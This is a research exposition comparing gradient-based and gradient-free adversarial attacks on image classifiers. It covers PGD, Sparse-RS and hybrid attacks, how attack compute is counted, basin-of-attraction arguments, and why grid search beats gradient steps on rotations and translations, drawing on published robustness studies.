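# Adversarial attacks that combine gradient steps with gradient-free search

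## What are gradient steps and gradient-free search, and how can an attack combine them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier that recognises a hog in a photograph can label it "airliner" after an attacker slightly changes the pixel values, although a person still sees a hog. An adversarial attack is a procedure that looks for such a change. Some attacks follow the model's gradient, the vector of slopes that shows which small changes increase the model's error most. Others try candidate changes and keep the best one, and hybrid attacks combine the two methods.

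The limits define the attack's search space. They might allow every pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range, let 20 pixels take any colour, or permit rotations up to some angle. Within that space, an attack needs a number to optimize, and it commonly tries to raise the loss or lower the margin. The loss measures how badly the model does on the input. For classifiers, it is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the hog scores 4.0 and the airliner 3.2, the margin is 0.8. The attack succeeds exactly when the margin drops below zero.

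An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, further divides black-box access by what the model returns: scores for all classes, scores for the top few, or only a label.

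Researchers attack their own models mainly to measure robustness. They report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. The figure is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

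### Following the gradient

Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, puts the attacker's task as a maximisation: find the point in the allowed set where the loss is highest. With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to every input number at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses these slopes over and over. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

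xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the current input, ℓ the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient and α the step size. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. (This is still called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Π is projection, which returns the input to the nearest allowed point. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 and may move by at most 0.03. If a step moves it from 0.52 to 0.54, projection puts it back at 0.53.

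*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Part of the reason is an experiment in which PGD was started from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues, who ran the experiment, conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better points. Their evidence came from attacks that could change every pixel slightly, so it may not apply to other search spaces.

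### Searching without gradients

Grid search picks evenly spaced values for each variable and tries every combination. Ten values for each of three variables make 1,000 candidates, which is few enough to try. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 variables, which is far too many for grid search.

Random search with greedy acceptance makes random changes to a starting point and keeps each one only if it improves the true loss. Sparse-RS, a black-box attack that changes only a few pixels, works this way. It swaps some of the pixels it has changed for others picked at random, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the result only if the loss improves. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, and mixes and mutates the better ones to form the next generation. GenAttack is an example from Royer's survey of methods.

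Zeroth-order estimation approximates a gradient using only the model's outputs. The attacker changes one input variable by a small amount h, then divides the resulting change in loss by h to estimate the slope for that variable. A full estimate for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries (each query evaluates the target model on one input), so practical versions change the input along a few random directions instead. Suya and colleagues report that on neural networks, estimation tends to do better when the goal is the smallest possible change, and gradient-free search tends to do better when the limits are fixed in advance. Only search makes sense for a model with no gradient to estimate, such as one built from hard thresholds.

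Neither gradient steps nor gradient-free search is stronger on every model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares Sparse-RS with sPGD, a version of PGD for attacks on a few pixels, at 10,000 steps each. On one CIFAR-10 model, the better of two sPGD variants left 75.0% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 35.2%. Testing with sPGD alone would have overstated that model's robustness by about 40 percentage points. On a model for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, sPGD was the stronger attack, leaving 30.5% correctly classified compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

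### How far a gradient can be trusted

An attacker uses the gradient of the loss at one point to predict the loss at another. If g is the gradient at x and d is the move from x, the predicted change in the loss is the inner product ⟨g, d⟩. Each slope in g is multiplied by the distance moved in that variable, and the products are added. The prediction would be exact if the slopes stayed constant along the move, but they change, and the error depends on how fast they change.

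The standard assumption is smoothness. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) calls a function L-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. The prediction error is then at most

(L/2) · ‖d‖²

where ‖d‖ is the length of the move. This is a textbook result, which *Convex Optimization* (2014) states as a lemma, and the argument is short. The true change is the sum of the slopes met along the path from x to x + d. After a fraction t of the path the gradient has drifted from g by at most L·t·‖d‖, which contributes an error of at most L·t·‖d‖² at that point. Averaging t from 0 to 1 gives the factor one half.

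A one-variable loss illustrates the effect of the square. Suppose the loss changes by 2d − 5d² when the attacker moves by d. The slope at the start is then 2, and L is 10.

| Move d | Predicted change (2d) | True change (2d − 5d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.4 | +0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | +2.00 | −3.00 |

For a move of length 0.1, the prediction is slightly too optimistic. At 1.0 it has the wrong sign, and following it would have made the model more secure. The predicted gain grows in proportion to the length of the move, but the possible error grows with the square of the length, so beyond a certain range the gradient no longer guarantees a gain. For a move straight along the gradient, that range is 2‖g‖/L, which is 0.4 here. It increases with the steepness of the slope and decreases with how rapidly the slope changes.

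This is why the search space matters. If a PGD attack shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the squared length of the total change is about 3.0. Switching all three colour channels of a single pixel from one extreme to the other also gives a squared length of 3. But PGD covers the distance in small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each. A step of 2/255 per value has a sixteenth of the full change's squared length, and therefore a sixteenth of the possible error, but a quarter of the predicted gain. An attack that recolours a pixel in one jump can't correct its prediction with a new gradient partway through.

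Mądry and colleagues observed the drift in practice. Larger perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image. Some successful ones had a negative inner product with it, so judging by that gradient alone, they should have lowered the loss.

No single L holds across the whole space for many networks, because their activation functions have kinks where the slope jumps. In practice, hardly anyone knows the value of L either. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves a version of the bound for single pixels, but it doesn't estimate the constant and instead compares predictions with true changes directly. The bound explains why a gradient fails, but finding out whether it fails on a given model takes measurement, especially because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

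### Four ways to combine the two

In the oldest combination, search picks the starting points and gradient steps refine them. PGD with random restarts is a simple hybrid of this kind, since a random starting point can lie in a region that no sequence of small steps from the original image would reach. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced sPGD, which builds the restart into the run. sPGD keeps a mask of the pixels that may change. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the attack has not succeeded, sPGD draws a new mask at random. Gradients can also supply the starting point for search. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can run a gradient attack on a surrogate, their own stand-in for the target model, and start the search on the target from the result.

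A tighter combination uses gradients to propose changes and search to accept or reject them. In GRS, the attack from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, each step picks pixels at random, favouring those that the gradient ranks highly, and sets their colours by the gradient's sign. It then runs the model on the changed image and keeps the change only if the loss improves. If the gradient's prediction is wrong, GRS wastes one step, whereas sPGD, which accepts every step, moves to a worse position and computes the next gradient from there.

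An attack can also run both methods unchanged, one after the other, with each later one working only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Sparse-AutoAttack, also from *Sparse-PGD*, runs two variants of sPGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. Suya and colleagues did something similar against a black-box target. They attacked four surrogate models with gradients, sent the results to the target, and ran Square Attack, a random search, on the images that had failed to fool it. This hybrid and Square Attack alone both broke every image, but the hybrid needed an average of 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone.

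Finally, an attack can use search for some variables and gradient steps for others. Small steps make sense for the colours of the changed pixels, which are continuous, but not for the discrete choice of which pixels to change. An early version of GRS divided the variables roughly this way. It used search to accept or reject pixel swaps, and on a quarter of its steps it took small gradient-sign steps on the colours. The colour steps did not help on the two ImageNet models used for tuning. Removing them left robust accuracy at 10.6% on one model and lowered it from 9.6% to 9.4% on the other. Each new pixel already received a good colour when it was added, so adjusting the colours further only left fewer steps for swaps.

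### What a step costs

To show that a hybrid attack is stronger than another attack given the same compute, we need a unit of compute. One forward-pass unit is the compute used to evaluate the model once on one input. A backward pass conventionally counts as two units, so a gradient step, which uses both passes, takes three units, while a query takes one. A budget of 3,000 units therefore allows 1,000 gradient steps or 3,000 random candidates.

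The factor of two comes from training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted the operations and found that a backward pass usually takes about twice as many as a forward pass, with a range from one to three times. In most layers, the backward pass involves two multiplications, each roughly the size of the forward pass's. The first computes the gradient for the layer's weights, and the second computes the gradient that the previous layer needs. An attack changes the input but not the weights, so it needs only the second. Code that skips the first should bring a backward pass close to one unit of compute, in which case the convention overstates how much compute gradient attacks use.

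*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 implementations of gradient attacks, instead counts every forward and every backward pass as one and stops each attack at 2,000. It rejects a limit on iterations because one attack may need two passes per iteration, while another may run restarts or a search for its own settings within each iteration. Counting passes is imperfect too, since two implementations of nearly the same attack on CIFAR-10 both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes but took 282 and 692 seconds.

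Changing the unit of measurement can reverse a ranking of attacks. These figures compare the computation used by one sPGD run and one Sparse-RS run with a limit of 10,000 steps. The times come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* and are for one CIFAR-10 model on one graphics processor.

| Measure of cost | sPGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations per image, at most | 10,000 | 10,000 |
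| Forward and backward passes per image, at most | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Forward-pass units per image, at most | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Seconds per 1,000 images | 138 | 423 |

Sparse-RS needs a third as much computation inside the model but takes three times as long to run. *Sparse-PGD* reports a smaller gap in running time, 42 minutes against 59, on different hardware and a different model. Running time also depends on the work an attack does outside the model and on how well its code is written, so it is a poor basis for judging the underlying idea, though it may be what an attacker cares about.

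Suya and colleagues give two more examples of rankings that reverse when attacks are compared by running time. Among attacks that use surrogates, SMI-FGSM slightly outperformed MIDI-FGSM after equal numbers of iterations. But MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Among attacks that see only the target's label, a method based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of past answers to choose each new query, succeeded more often than the random search RayS when queries were few. But the Bayesian method took so long to compute its queries that RayS was well ahead at equal running time. An attacker who pays for each query, or fears that many queries will attract attention, would therefore choose the Bayesian method, while one who has a copy of the model and is limited only by their own computing time would choose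 RayS.

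## Why can a few gradient steps beat more searching at the same budget?

A gradient step takes about as much compute as testing three random candidates, so an attack that uses its budget on gradient steps tries far fewer starting points. It can still succeed more often, because a starting point only has to lie in a region from which gradient steps lead to an adversarial example, and that region can be much larger than the set of adversarial examples.

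### The region around a success

Researchers in optimization call such a region a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a local method, such as repeated gradient steps, climbs to the same peak. *Local Optima Networks of the Quadratic Assignment Problem* (2011) points out that the basin's share of the search space is the probability that a climb from one random start reaches that peak. The basin depends on the method as well as the landscape, because five short steps may stop below a peak that fifty would reach.

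Wei, Clerx and Mirams (2024), in *Where's Ben Nevis?*, measured basins on an elevation map of Great Britain, where the goal is to find the highest point, the top of Ben Nevis. The map has 364 million grid points and 957,174 local peaks. A climber who always moves to the steepest higher neighbour reaches the top of Ben Nevis from 878 of the grid points, or one start in 414,938. Each climb uses several height evaluations, and Wei and colleagues put the total for repeated random climbs at roughly one to ten million. Picking grid points at random would take 364 million evaluations on average, which is tens to hundreds of times more.

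An attacker's task is easier than finding Ben Nevis, because any point with a margin below zero counts as a success. A start therefore succeeds if it lies in the basin of any sufficiently high peak. If every peak above 600 metres counted on the map, about one start in 60 would lead to one. When an attack may change every pixel slightly, the successful basins together can cover nearly the whole space. This would explain why the 100,000 PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at such similar loss values.

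### A worked budget

The following example is constructed, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Successful points fill 1% of the search space, and the attacker has 100 forward-pass units. Random search tests 100 independent candidates and fails only if all of them miss, so it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A hybrid attack picks a random start, takes five gradient steps at three units each, and uses one unit to check the final point. Each start uses 16 units, so the budget allows six starts, with four units left over. Suppose the steps succeed from every point in a surrounding region and from nowhere else. If the region fills 20% of the space, the hybrid succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%, which beats random search. If it fills 10%, the hybrid's probability of success is 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%, and random search does better.

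The two attacks break even when they are equally likely to fail. If r is the region's share of the space, that means

(1 − r)⁶ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

The sixth root of 0.366 is about 0.846, so r is about 15%. Each start uses 16 units, enough to test 16 random candidates, which together have an almost 16% chance of finding a success. The region must therefore be about 16 times as large as the set of successful points. Taking more steps raises this requirement. With ten steps, each start uses 31 units, the budget allows only three starts, and the region must fill 28% of the space.

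The result also depends on whether a gradient step counts as three units of the budget, two (if the code skips the weight gradients) or one (if the comparison is at equal numbers of steps).

| Units per gradient step | Starts | Success, region 10% | Success, region 20% | Break-even region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 47% | 74% | 15% |
| 2 | 9 | 61% | 87% | 11% |
| 1 | 16 | 81% | 97% | 6% |

With a region of 10%, the same hybrid attack does worse than random search under the first convention and easily beats it under the last.

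The hybrid helps most when successful points are rare but gradient steps can reach them from a large surrounding region. If successful points filled 0.01% of the space and gradient steps could reach them from 10% of it, random search would succeed 1% of the time and the hybrid 47% of the time.

The example compares the hybrid with blind sampling, the weakest kind of search. Random search that keeps only improvements also climbs, so it too can start anywhere in a basin. Gradients can find the uphill direction using less of the budget than this kind of search, and how much less depends on the number of variables.

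### How the number of variables changes the price of a slope

An attacker without gradients can measure the slope along q random directions, all at right angles to one another, and combine the results into an estimate. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, show how good that estimate is. If the input has d variables, the expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is

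E[cos²] = q/d

A cosine of 1 means that the estimated and true gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. To derive the formula, we scale the true gradient to length 1 and split it into components along d random perpendicular directions. The squares of the components add up to 1, and because the directions are random, the squares all have the same average, 1/d. The attacker measures q of the components, and the squares of those add up to the squared cosine, which is therefore q/d on average. No other way of combining the same measurements gets closer to the true gradient.

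For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. With 50 queries, plus one for the loss at the current image, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.016. The cosine is then about 0.13, so the estimate points about 83 degrees away from the true gradient. A backward pass gives the exact gradient for two units of budget.

On an L-smooth loss, the guaranteed gain from a step of well-chosen size is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient. A step along the 50-query estimate therefore guarantees only 1.6% as much gain as a step along the true gradient. Matching one gradient step, which uses three units of the budget, takes about 61 estimated steps, or 3,072 queries. Using more queries per step reduces the number of steps but leaves the total unchanged. These figures compare guaranteed gains, not typical ones, but they show why search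 needs so many queries when there are many variables.

The gradient estimate is worse for larger images. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an ImageNet input with about 270,000 numbers, where 50 queries produce an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.014. The paper improves the estimate by favouring directions close to a second model's gradient. A similar limit applies when the target returns only a label. *QEBA* (2020) proves that the expected cosine is then at most a constant times the square root of the ratio of queries to dimensions.

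Gradient steps lose this advantage when there are only three variables. One query at the current point and one along each variable are enough to estimate all three slopes. This uses four units of budget, while a gradient step gets roughly the same information with three. Grid search is also feasible, and it doesn't depend on slopes. Rotating and shifting an image involves only three variables, so researchers have been able to measure those loss surfaces directly.

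The number of dimensions also affects how much larger the region is than the set of successful points. If the region is twice as wide in every direction, it is 8 times as large in three dimensions, 16 times in four and 1,024 times in ten. A hybrid that needs the region to be 16 times as large to match searching alone would do worse in three dimensions, equally well in four and better in ten, as long as random starts still land in the region often enough.

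Experiments on black-box attacks only partly support the dimension argument. *GRAPE* (2026) introduces a local method that estimates a gradient from queries and refines the estimate before each step. On CIFAR-10, random search needed 9.4 times as many queries as this method, and Bayesian optimization over the whole space needed 7.5 times as many. But other local methods that follow estimated gradients needed 3.8 to 4.7 times as many, so they were only 2 to 2.5 times as efficient as random search.

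Square Attack, a greedy random search that changes square patches of the image, is the main counterexample. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, report that on ImageNet it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack for the same limits, a method that in effect estimates the signs of the gradient. On some benchmarks it also beat white-box gradient attacks. The q/d formula doesn't apply to Square Attack, because its directions are far from uniformly random. It starts from vertical stripes, to which image networks are especially sensitive, and pushes nearly every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range. Knowing which kinds of change tend to work can make up for not having a gradient.

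### Global search with a local refinement step

Chemists have long combined search with local steps to find the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. Their method, basin hopping, moves downhill to a local minimum, shifts the atoms at random, moves downhill again and decides whether to keep the new minimum. Wales and Doye explain in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters* that this makes the search easier because it assigns every point the energy of the minimum reached by going downhill from it, which flattens each basin without changing the lowest minimum. They used the method to find the lowest known structures for all clusters of up to 110 atoms in a standard model, including several that no unbiased search had found before.

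*A Performance Analysis of Basin Hopping Compared to Established Metaheuristics* (Baioletti, Santucci and Tomassini, 2024) compared basin hopping with three gradient-free searches, allowing each method the same number of function evaluations. Basin hopping's local step used gradients, which the software can estimate from function values when it has no formula for them. On standard test functions, basin hopping did almost as well as CMA-ES, a strong evolutionary method and the best of the three gradient-free searches there. It did better than CMA-ES on two problems of cluster energy. These results are fair evidence for combining search with gradients.

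Wei and colleagues also gave every optimizer the same budget of 50,000 height evaluations per run and tuned any settings it had. Differential evolution, an evolutionary search that finished here with a local polishing step, found Ben Nevis in 87% of runs. Dual annealing, which also includes a local step, found it in 52%. CMA-ES and particle swarm optimization, which have no separate local step, reached 14% and 5%. But restarting a local method at random points succeeded in 25% of runs, while a more elaborate combination of global sampling with the same local method succeeded in only 18%. Most of the local steps used Nelder–Mead, a gradient-free method, so the experiment is stronger evidence for local refinement than for gradients. It also has only two variables, so gradients would save few evaluations.

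*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026), the largest recent comparison on attack problems, tests seven evolutionary and related methods under equal limits of 500 candidates per round and 500 rounds. None of them uses gradients, so the comparison includes no hybrids. A separate local search, also gradient-free, ended at different perturbations on different runs, which Zarzecki and Arabas take as evidence of many local optima.

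Their results show how little a global search may achieve in 3,072 dimensions. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.1 and the objective had no penalty for large changes, the seven methods succeeded on between 1% and 29% of the CIFAR-10 images. Every success came at the very start of a run. The full budget of 250,000 queries would have been enough for 81 complete gradient estimates or, for an attacker with access to the model, more than 83,000 gradient steps.

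*SA-FGSM* (Benchaira and Cherif, 2026) describes a recent attack that runs 20 to 81 steps of simulated annealing, a global random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, and then takes one full-sized gradient step. The paper reports an average success rate of 83.6% for this attack, compared with 51.9% for gradient attacks such as PGD. It compares running times but does not equalise budgets. Unequal budgets alone can't explain the gap, because by the published algorithm the attack's shortest version uses about 44 units, while PGD with 100 steps uses 300.

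Other problems make the result hard to interpret. The published formula rewards a lower loss during the annealing phase, which would lead the search away from adversarial examples. PGD always started from the unchanged image, so it had no random restarts. One baseline, APGD, produced perturbations about a quarter the size of PGD's, which suggests it ran under different settings. Benchaira and Cherif didn't test the annealing without the final gradient step, so we don't know how much the gradient contributed.

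### When the argument fails

Gradient steps waste the budget if most of them lead to peaks that are too low. On the map of Britain, 2,180 starting points lead to lower bumps on Ben Nevis, more than twice as many as lead to its top. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) found that higher peaks on artificial landscapes often have wider basins, but the best peak still became harder to reach as the number of peaks grew. In the quadratic assignment problem, which asks how to place facilities to minimize transport costs between them, the share of the space that leads to the best solution shrank exponentially with problem size.

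Many local optima are less of a problem when a search can move from one to a better one. *Mechanisms for Quantum Advantage in Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions* (2025) shows that basin hopping can handle the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in ripples, because a random jump from one ripple can land in a lower one. Basin hopping gets stuck on a modified version in which the local minima themselves form traps.

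Flat regions are worse, because they give a gradient attack no direction to follow. Wei and colleagues had to add an artificial slope to the sea around Britain, since many optimizers would otherwise have stopped there. Gradient masking can have the same effect in a classifier, and it also harms attacks that estimate gradients from small differences in the loss. If the gradient steps in the worked example made no progress, the hybrid would have only its six starting points, and its chance of success would fall to 6%, compared with 63% for random search.

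Finally, gradient steps may raise the loss without causing a misclassification. Zarzecki and Arabas subtracted a penalty for the size of the perturbation from the loss. When they made the penalty very heavy and again limited changes to 0.1, the method with the best average score on CIFAR-10 fooled the classifier on 21% of images, the lowest rate of the seven methods, while the one with the worst score had the highest rate, 65%. A method that optimizes such an objective better is a weaker attack, whether or not it uses gradients.

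## Why does grid search beat gradients on rotations and translations?

An attacker who may only rotate and shift an image has just three dimensions to search and can compute exact gradients. Gradient steps still miss most of the adversarial examples that a plain grid search finds. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on image classifiers and plotted the loss surfaces to see where the gradient attack failed.

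### Three parameters and three attacks

Each attack chooses an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of about 10% of the image size. The largest shift was 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Black pixels filled the gaps at the edges.

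Rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the positions of the new image, so the transformation has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation makes each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. The weights change continuously with the angle and the shifts, so the pixel values have slopes with respect to all three parameters. For the angle, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂θ)

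where ℓ is the loss and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. One backward pass gives this slope and the two for the shifts.

The gradient attack starts from random parameters and takes 200 PGD steps, each 1% of the parameter range. The grid attack tries 5 values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 candidates. The third attack, worst-of-10, draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

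The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, under each attack and under a single random transformation. The last row gives the amount of computation, which follows from the numbers of steps and candidates.

| Model | Unchanged images | One random draw | Gradient steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
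| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel attacks | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |
| Cost in forward-pass units | – | 1 | about 600 | 10 | 775 |

Differences in compute can't explain these results. The grid uses 29% more compute than the gradient attack, but worst-of-10 uses a sixtieth as much as the gradient attack and still beats it on every model in the table. Even without counting backward passes, the gradient attack uses 20 times as much compute as worst-of-10.

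The 200 gradient steps had almost no effect on the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The attack starts from a random transformation, and a single random transformation without any gradient steps left accuracy about as low as the full attack did. On the ImageNet model trained on random rotations and shifts, the gradient attack did not reduce accuracy below its level on unchanged images. Anyone testing that model with gradients alone would have concluded that rotations and shifts do not harm it, but grid search halved its accuracy.

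Gradient steps helped most on the CIFAR-10 model trained against pixel attacks, where they lowered accuracy 25 points more than a single random draw did, though ten random draws lowered it further. Gradients may have helped more on this model because such training tends to smooth a model's loss.

### A correct slope that leads nowhere

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random images against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces had many local peaks, most of them too low to cause a misclassification, so gradient ascent would reach a high enough peak from only a few starting points. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but the gradient attack stalled on large flat areas.

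The angles that fooled the ImageNet models formed scattered intervals, so an image might be misclassified at one angle, correctly classified a few degrees later, and then misclassified again. Images also differed greatly in how many transformations caused them to be misclassified. Ten random draws left 20.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, compared with the 0.609¹⁰, or about 0.7%, expected if every image were equally vulnerable. The difference arises because many images are vulnerable to only a small part of the grid.

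Short steps don't explain why gradients did worse than grid search. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) followed the same settings on small images and gives the step sizes as 0.3° and 0.03 pixels. At those sizes, 200 steps in one direction cover 60° and 6 pixels, the full width of the search space.

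Gradients work poorly on rotations and translations because the slopes change quickly as the image moves. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and the image slides past a fixed point. As the shift grows from 0 to 1 pixel, the value at that point rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a slope of +0.6. From 1 to 2 pixels it falls to 0.3, a slope of −0.5. The slope at a shift of half a pixel is correct, but extending it to 2 pixels predicts a value of 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1 (white).

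Rotation turns every part of an image by the same angle. One degree moves a pixel at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.3 pixels, and a pixel at the edge of a 299-pixel ImageNet image by about 2.6. A few degrees can therefore move an outline or a patch of fur well away from where it was when the gradient was computed.

Like a rotation, a pixel attack changes pixel values quickly, but it can move each value in whichever direction raises the loss. A rotation changes all the values together, so the chain rule adds up thousands of changes, some raising the loss and others lowering it, which largely cancel. And an attacker who can adjust only the angle has no way around the dip in loss beyond a low peak. Engstrom and colleagues likewise suspect that the peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few dimensions.

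### Do finer grids find much more?

The grid tests only a sample of the possible rotations and translations, so the accuracies it gives are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared it with a finer grid of 7,500 points (10 × 10 × 75) on nine models trained to resist rotations and translations. The models classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The finer grid took almost ten times as much computation and lowered measured accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points.

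All of those images are 32 pixels wide. On ImageNet, five values for each shift leave 12 pixels between grid points, so the 31.4% in the table could be a looser bound.

Yang and colleagues also confirmed that gradients are a weak attack. One of their CIFAR-10 models correctly classified 91.8% of unchanged images, 89.9% after the gradient attack and 69.7% after the grid search. They had trained this model against the gradient attack, which probably made it unusually resistant to that attack.

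The same gradients were still useful in training. Yang and colleagues trained models on transformed images, with a penalty for giving an image and its transformed version different scores. The CIFAR-10 model kept 77.8% accuracy under the grid attack when the training transformations were found with five gradient steps, compared with 75.9% when they were the worst of 10 random draws and 76.8% when they were the worst of 20. Without the penalty, gradient steps did slightly worse (69.7%) than the worst of 10 draws (71.2%). So the gradients carry some information about rotations and translations, but too little to find the worst case reliably.

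### Refining many starting points

Engstrom and colleagues did not test the obvious hybrid, in which gradient steps refine each grid point. Five steps and a final check take 16 units, so refining all 775 points would take 12,400 units, more than the 7,500-point grid. Refining only the five best points would add 80 units to the grid search.

The closest later test is in *TSS* (2020), which introduces a way to certify classifiers against image transformations. It compares random draws with an equal number of PGD runs, each of which starts from a different point and tries to increase the cross-entropy loss. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of standard models under each attack, with rotations of up to 30° allowed.

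| Starting points | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6 | 25.2 | 47.8 | 39.6 |
| 20 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 44.4 | 38.4 |
| 50 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| 100 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 40.0 | 37.0 |

So refinement helps when there are few starting points, but the table compares methods at equal numbers of starts, not equal compute. On CIFAR-10, ten PGD runs did about as well as 20 to 50 random draws, so each run was worth two to five draws. A single gradient step and a final check already take as much compute as four draws, so PGD was unlikely to do better than random draws at equal compute. On ImageNet, ten runs did slightly better than 100 draws, so refinement would be worth the compute with up to three steps per start, and possibly more.

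With 100 starting points on CIFAR-10, taking gradient steps left more images correctly classified than testing the starting points alone. *TSS* suggests that raising the cross-entropy can lead PGD away from misclassifications. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the model is wrong and the cross-entropy is 0.80. If the correct class has 0.40 and three others have 0.20 each, the model is right, but the cross-entropy is higher, at 0.92. An attack can avoid losing misclassifications this way by also testing its starting points and keeping any that fool the model.

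Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) saw a similar effect in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*. Their attack normally stops as soon as the model makes a mistake. When they turned off this early stopping, the attack's success rate fell by about two percentage points.

### When gradients win with more parameters

The best counterexample to the grid's advantage is an attack by Hsiung and colleagues that changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast and rotates the image by up to 10°. It optimizes one of these five parameters at a time, with ten gradient steps and five restarts, and succeeded more often than grid search with less computation. By their formula, it needs 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 gradient steps, or about 750 units. A grid with five values per parameter needs 3,125 queries, and one with ten values needs 100,000.

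Four of the experiment's parameters are colour changes and the angle has a third of its usual range, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients work well on rotation. *TSS* gives some evidence that colour is easier for gradients. When the attacks on the CIFAR-10 model could also change brightness by up to 20%, ten PGD runs reduced accuracy to 12.2% and 100 random draws reduced it to 13.0%.

Letting individual pixels move may also help gradient attacks. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) adds small local pixel movements to the rotation and shift, and its plots show a much smoother loss surface. That would fit the argument about dimensions, since the attack can now go around a dip, but a plot shows only a slice of the surface.

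### Searching more cleverly than a grid

A better gradient-free search can also reduce the computation needed. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced GeoRobust, which tests the centre of the search space, divides the space into thirds along each parameter, and tests the centres of the new boxes. It then divides the most promising boxes again. A box is promising if its centre has a low margin or if it is large enough that it could contain a point with a much lower margin.

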